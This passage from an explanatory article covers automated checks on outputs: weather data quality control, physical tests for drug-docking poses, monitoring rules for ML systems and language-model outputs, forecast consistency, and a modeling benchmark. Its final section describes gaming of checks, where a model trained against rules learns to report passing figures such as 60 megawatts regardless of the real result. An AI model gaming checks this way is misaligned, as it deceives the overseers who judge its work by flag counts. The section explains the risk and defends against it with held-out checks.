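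Tavolato and Isaksen examined 18 months of observations and found that outliers became steadily rarer as their difference from the forecast grew. This suggested that most were not gross errors, which are unrelated to the weather and would make very large differences about as common as moderately large ones. In September 2009 the center therefore began to give outliers from ground stations, balloons and aircraft reduced weight, where before it had given them almost none. A reading far from the forecast still affects the result, but the effect stops growing once the difference passes a certain size.

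NORDKLIM, a joint program of the Nordic weather services, reports that comparing observations with a short-range forecast detects about 90% of errors at the Swedish weather service but increases the risk of removing good data.

### Drug molecules that could not exist

Chemists who design drugs use *docking* software to predict the position and shape a small molecule takes when it fits into a protein, called its *pose*. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are within 2 ångströms, on average, of their positions in a real crystal (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter). Bonds between carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms long, so a pose can meet this standard and still have impossible bonds.

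Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, introduced a program that applies 18 tests to each pose.

| Group | What the six tests require |
|---|---|
| Chemical identity | The file loads; the molecule obeys basic chemical rules; its formula, bonds, left- or right-handedness and arrangement around double bonds match the molecule that the user supplied |
| Shape of the molecule | Bond lengths and angles are no more than 25% outside their expected limits; aromatic rings and carbon double bonds are flat to within 0.25 ångströms; unbonded atoms are not too close together; the energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule |
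| Fit with its surroundings | The molecule keeps a minimum distance from the protein and from two kinds of helper molecules, and less than 7.5% of its volume overlaps with any of them |

The limits are deliberately loose. Buttenschoen and colleagues checked them against molecules in real crystals, which should nearly all pass. An earlier study had set the energy limit at 7 times the average, which would reject about 5% of real crystal structures. Buttenschoen and colleagues' limit of 100 times the average rejected only two of the 393 real structures in their two test sets. By testing a rule on outputs known to be correct, designers can measure its false rejections before anyone uses it.

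The tests changed the ranking of docking programs. The table shows results for 85 well-known complexes, each a protein with a small molecule attached. Gold and AutoDock Vina are older programs with physical rules built in, and the others use deep learning.

| Program | Within 2 ångströms | Within 2 ångströms and passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | 59% | 6% |
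| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock fell from first place to third, and TankBind lost nine-tenths of its apparent successes. Among the deep-learning programs, TankBind often got a molecule's handedness wrong, Uni-Mol produced bonds of the wrong length, and EquiBind placed molecules so that they collided with the protein. The papers that introduced these programs had claimed, based only on distance measurements, that they beat the older ones.

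Physical tests mattered less on a second set of 308 newer complexes, none of which the deep-learning programs had seen in training. Gold and AutoDock Vina led with or without the tests. With them, AutoDock Vina succeeded on 58% of the complexes, Gold on 55% and DiffDock on 12%. DiffDock still produced more physically valid poses than the other deep-learning programs, but few were in the right place. Buttenschoen and colleagues had to compare the poses with real crystal structures to find this, because a physically possible molecule in the wrong position passes all the tests.

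After a repair step that moved the atoms to lower the energy, many more poses from deep-learning programs passed, and some moved closer to the true pose, but the best of these programs still did worse than the older ones. The comparison covers programs published up to February 2023, so it does not show how current ones would rank.

### Rules for machine-learning systems

Companies run many models whose outputs they cannot quickly check against real outcomes. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held focus groups with 37 people from seven teams in banking, e-commerce and technology, and asked how they noticed failures.

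Only two of the seven teams described written rules based on knowledge of the subject, often called *assertions*. One kind required a customer's age to be between 0 and 120. Another compared how often a model gave an answer with how often it was expected to. If a model normally answers "yes" for about 5% of customers and suddenly does so for 20%, either the customers or the model must have changed. In five of the focus groups, people said they relied on colleagues' unwritten judgment.

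Unwritten checks can miss errors that look normal. One team took a few months to discover that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. A rule about the expected number of records might have caught this on the first day. But experts cannot list every case in advance, and they do not always agree on what is correct. Data scientists tended to compare a model's answers with the real frequency of an event, while managers compared them with the number of actions the business wanted.

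Teams also complained about false flags. One team reduced them by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as more missing values in the input and a shift in the model's answers. This works because two harmless changes seldom coincide, but the team will miss an error that shows up in only one signal. Teams also commonly recorded changes to their software without automatically linking them to changes in the output. A program could easily make that comparison, just as an expert checks whether a sudden change coincides with a new system.

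Rules are also easy to lose. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes engineers who set limits by individual judgment and record them only in chat threads or personal notes. When those engineers leave, the remaining staff may not know why an alarm sounds at 10% instead of 20%.

Language models need additional rules because much of their output is text. In *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose a way to write such rules into database queries. In their example, a model extracts passages from hospital records, summarizes each patient's history and picks out patients who probably have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The rules require dates of birth to have the right format, extracted passages to appear word for word in the record, the summary to agree with the record, and the reasoning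 about sepsis to be sound.

Ordinary code can check the first two rules, but a language model has to judge the others. Its judgment is not fully independent, since different models tend to make some of the same mistakes. The code checks can also miss problems. A passage copied word for word from an examination two years ago would satisfy the rule about extracts, although it does not describe the patient's present condition.

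Lee and colleagues propose a system that prompts the model to try again when an output breaks a rule, up to a set number of times. If the output still fails, the system can pass it on, drop the record or stop. They do not measure how many errors this design prevents.

Retrying until an answer passes the check works well only if the model is usually right. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, 10% are wrong and break a rule, and 10% are wrong but break none. With retries, 11% of the accepted answers will be wrong, compared with 20% without the rule. Now suppose that on a hard question only 1% of answers are right, 90% break a rule, and 9% are wrong but pass. With enough retries, 90% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

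### Forecasts that contradict each other

Consistency rules can reveal an AI forecaster's mistake before anyone knows the outcome. If a program gives a 60% chance that a parliament will pass a bill this year and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it will not, the two add up to 115%, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

Anyone willing to bet at those odds would lose money for certain. They would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the bill passes and $55 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. One of the tickets must win, so they would pay $115 to receive $100.

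Software can test other relationships in the same way. The chance that something happens by 2028 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2027. The chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one, and it must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

The program could repair the first contradiction by averaging the two estimates. A 55% chance that the bill fails implies a 45% chance that it passes, and the average of 60% and 45% is 52.5%. Whether or not the bill passes, the squared error of this average is lower than the mean squared error of the two estimates, but only by about 0.006. A large contradiction is more useful as a warning that the program has misinterpreted the question.

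Consistent forecasts can still be very inaccurate. A program that gives a 90% chance that the bill will pass and a 10% chance that it will not satisfies the first test, even if the bill has no support. So does a program that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and its opposite. Testers should ask the two questions separately, because a program that is given both together can subtract its first answer from 100% to get the second.

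### In range, consistent or true

It is easy to confuse whether an output's values are in range, whether they are consistent with each other, and whether they are true. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these questions in a test with 18 problems from mathematical modeling contests. In the test, AI systems write and run programs to answer practical questions, such as how to arrange the mirrors in a solar power plant. A set of rules gives an answer zero points if it violates a stated limit, and the remaining score depends on how close the answer is to those of prize-winning human teams.

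| Question | Example | Can a rule settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in range? | Each mirror stands between 2 and 6 meters high | Yes |
| Is it consistent? | The peak value is not below the average | Yes |
| Is it true? | The mirrors would really produce 60 megawatts | Only if the answer includes enough detail to recalculate the output |

One rule requires the reported power to be at least 60 megawatts. It rejects an answer of 55 but accepts any answer that reports 60, even if the mirrors would produce only 40. To check the real output, a program would need the position of every mirror, which the required answer did not include. Wu and colleagues suggest training models to supply such evidence.

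Seven answers, most of them about the solar plant, scored zero for breaking a rule. The best system scored about 65%, so most of the lost points came from answers that broke no rule. Some of those answers may have been reasonable. On one question about momentum in tennis, 10 of 11 prize-winning papers reached the opposite conclusion from the one Wu and colleagues first used as the reference. On other questions, models reported an index between 0 and 1, while some papers used a scale on which the answer was about 1,080.

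Rules can also expose a mistake in the answer key. In a problem about a traditional dragon dance, performers carry a long chain in which some parts move faster than the head. The head's speed, multiplied by how many times faster those parts move, must not exceed 2 meters per second. The reference answer, taken from a prize-winning paper, broke this limit. The AI systems had found the right value but lost points for disagreeing with the paper. Wu and colleagues corrected the reference answer.

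### Keeping the rules useful

Designers can reduce the harm from false rejections by keeping flagged outputs. NASA could recover its low ozone readings because the software had flagged them without deleting the original measurements. Lee and colleagues propose an option to drop a record, which is riskier. If the software dropped a patient from the list of possible sepsis cases because of a badly formatted date, the doctors reading the list would have no reason to notice. Some outputs should go to a person even if they pass every rule. The Croatian guidelines require staff to check any result that needs urgent medical attention before reporting it.

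People can find faults in a log of flags that they would miss in any single flag. From March to May 2007, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above freezing with a minus sign, so 5°C became −5°C. One such reading could be a random error, but Tavolato and Isaksen show that the full set had far too many large negative differences from the forecast. Lorenc writes that it is surprisingly hard to show a consistent benefit from checking individual observations, and thinks it is probably more important to collect statistics on each source and get its faults repaired.

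Laboratories can monitor flags in the same way. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* describes a program that tracks the percentage of patients' results that fail the delta check. If an analyzer starts to read 15% too high, many patients will seem to change in the same direction at once. To limit false alarms, the program warns staff only after the percentage is outside its limits three times in a row. This delay may let more wrong results reach doctors before the alarm.

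The rules also need testing. Wu and colleagues required their reference answers to pass and deliberately corrupted answers to fail. They removed two false flags found through these tests or later audits. They also used the proof checker Lean to confirm the rules' arithmetic, but Lean cannot detect a wrong limit. Limits need review whenever conditions change. For instance, a laboratory that begins to serve a cancer ward will see larger real changes, so its old limits will flag more correct results.

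### Training a system to pass

Developers can also train a model by rewarding outputs that pass a rule. Wu and colleagues propose setting a model's reward to zero whenever an answer breaks a rule. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, use a milder penalty in a program that grades engineering solutions, deducting points for impossible results such as a temperature below absolute zero. A model trained with such penalties may get better at physics, or it may only learn to avoid the numbers that are penalized.

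In the solar plant problem, a model could satisfy the power rule by designing a better plant or by reporting 60 megawatts regardless of the design, and the rule would reward both equally. Wu and colleagues propose training that also rewards closeness to human answers. This would make the second strategy less effective but would not rule it out, because a false figure of 60 could also be close to the human answer. They do not report results for this training.

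Nobody can tell from the number of flags which strategy a model has learned. In the earlier example, the system is wrong 10% of the time, and the check catches 60% of its wrong outputs and flags 5% of its correct ones. The check therefore flags 10.5% of all outputs, and 4.5% of the unflagged ones are wrong. If, after training, the system is still wrong 10% of the time but the check catches only 6% of its errors, flags fall by about half, to 5.1% of outputs, while the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong rises to 9.9%. A manager who saw only the number of flags would think the system had improved.

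Developers can guard against this by keeping some checks out of training. A team that trains docking software to produce correct bond lengths could test whether it also places fewer molecules inside the protein. If both kinds of failure become rarer, the software has probably learned some physics. If only the bond lengths improve, it may have learned only that rule. The team also needs to compare a sample of poses with real crystal structures, since a model could satisfy every physical rule and still put the molecule in the wrong place. The hidden checks stay informative only while nobody uses them to choose between versions of the model, because repeatedly adjusting the software until it passes them is in effect training on them.
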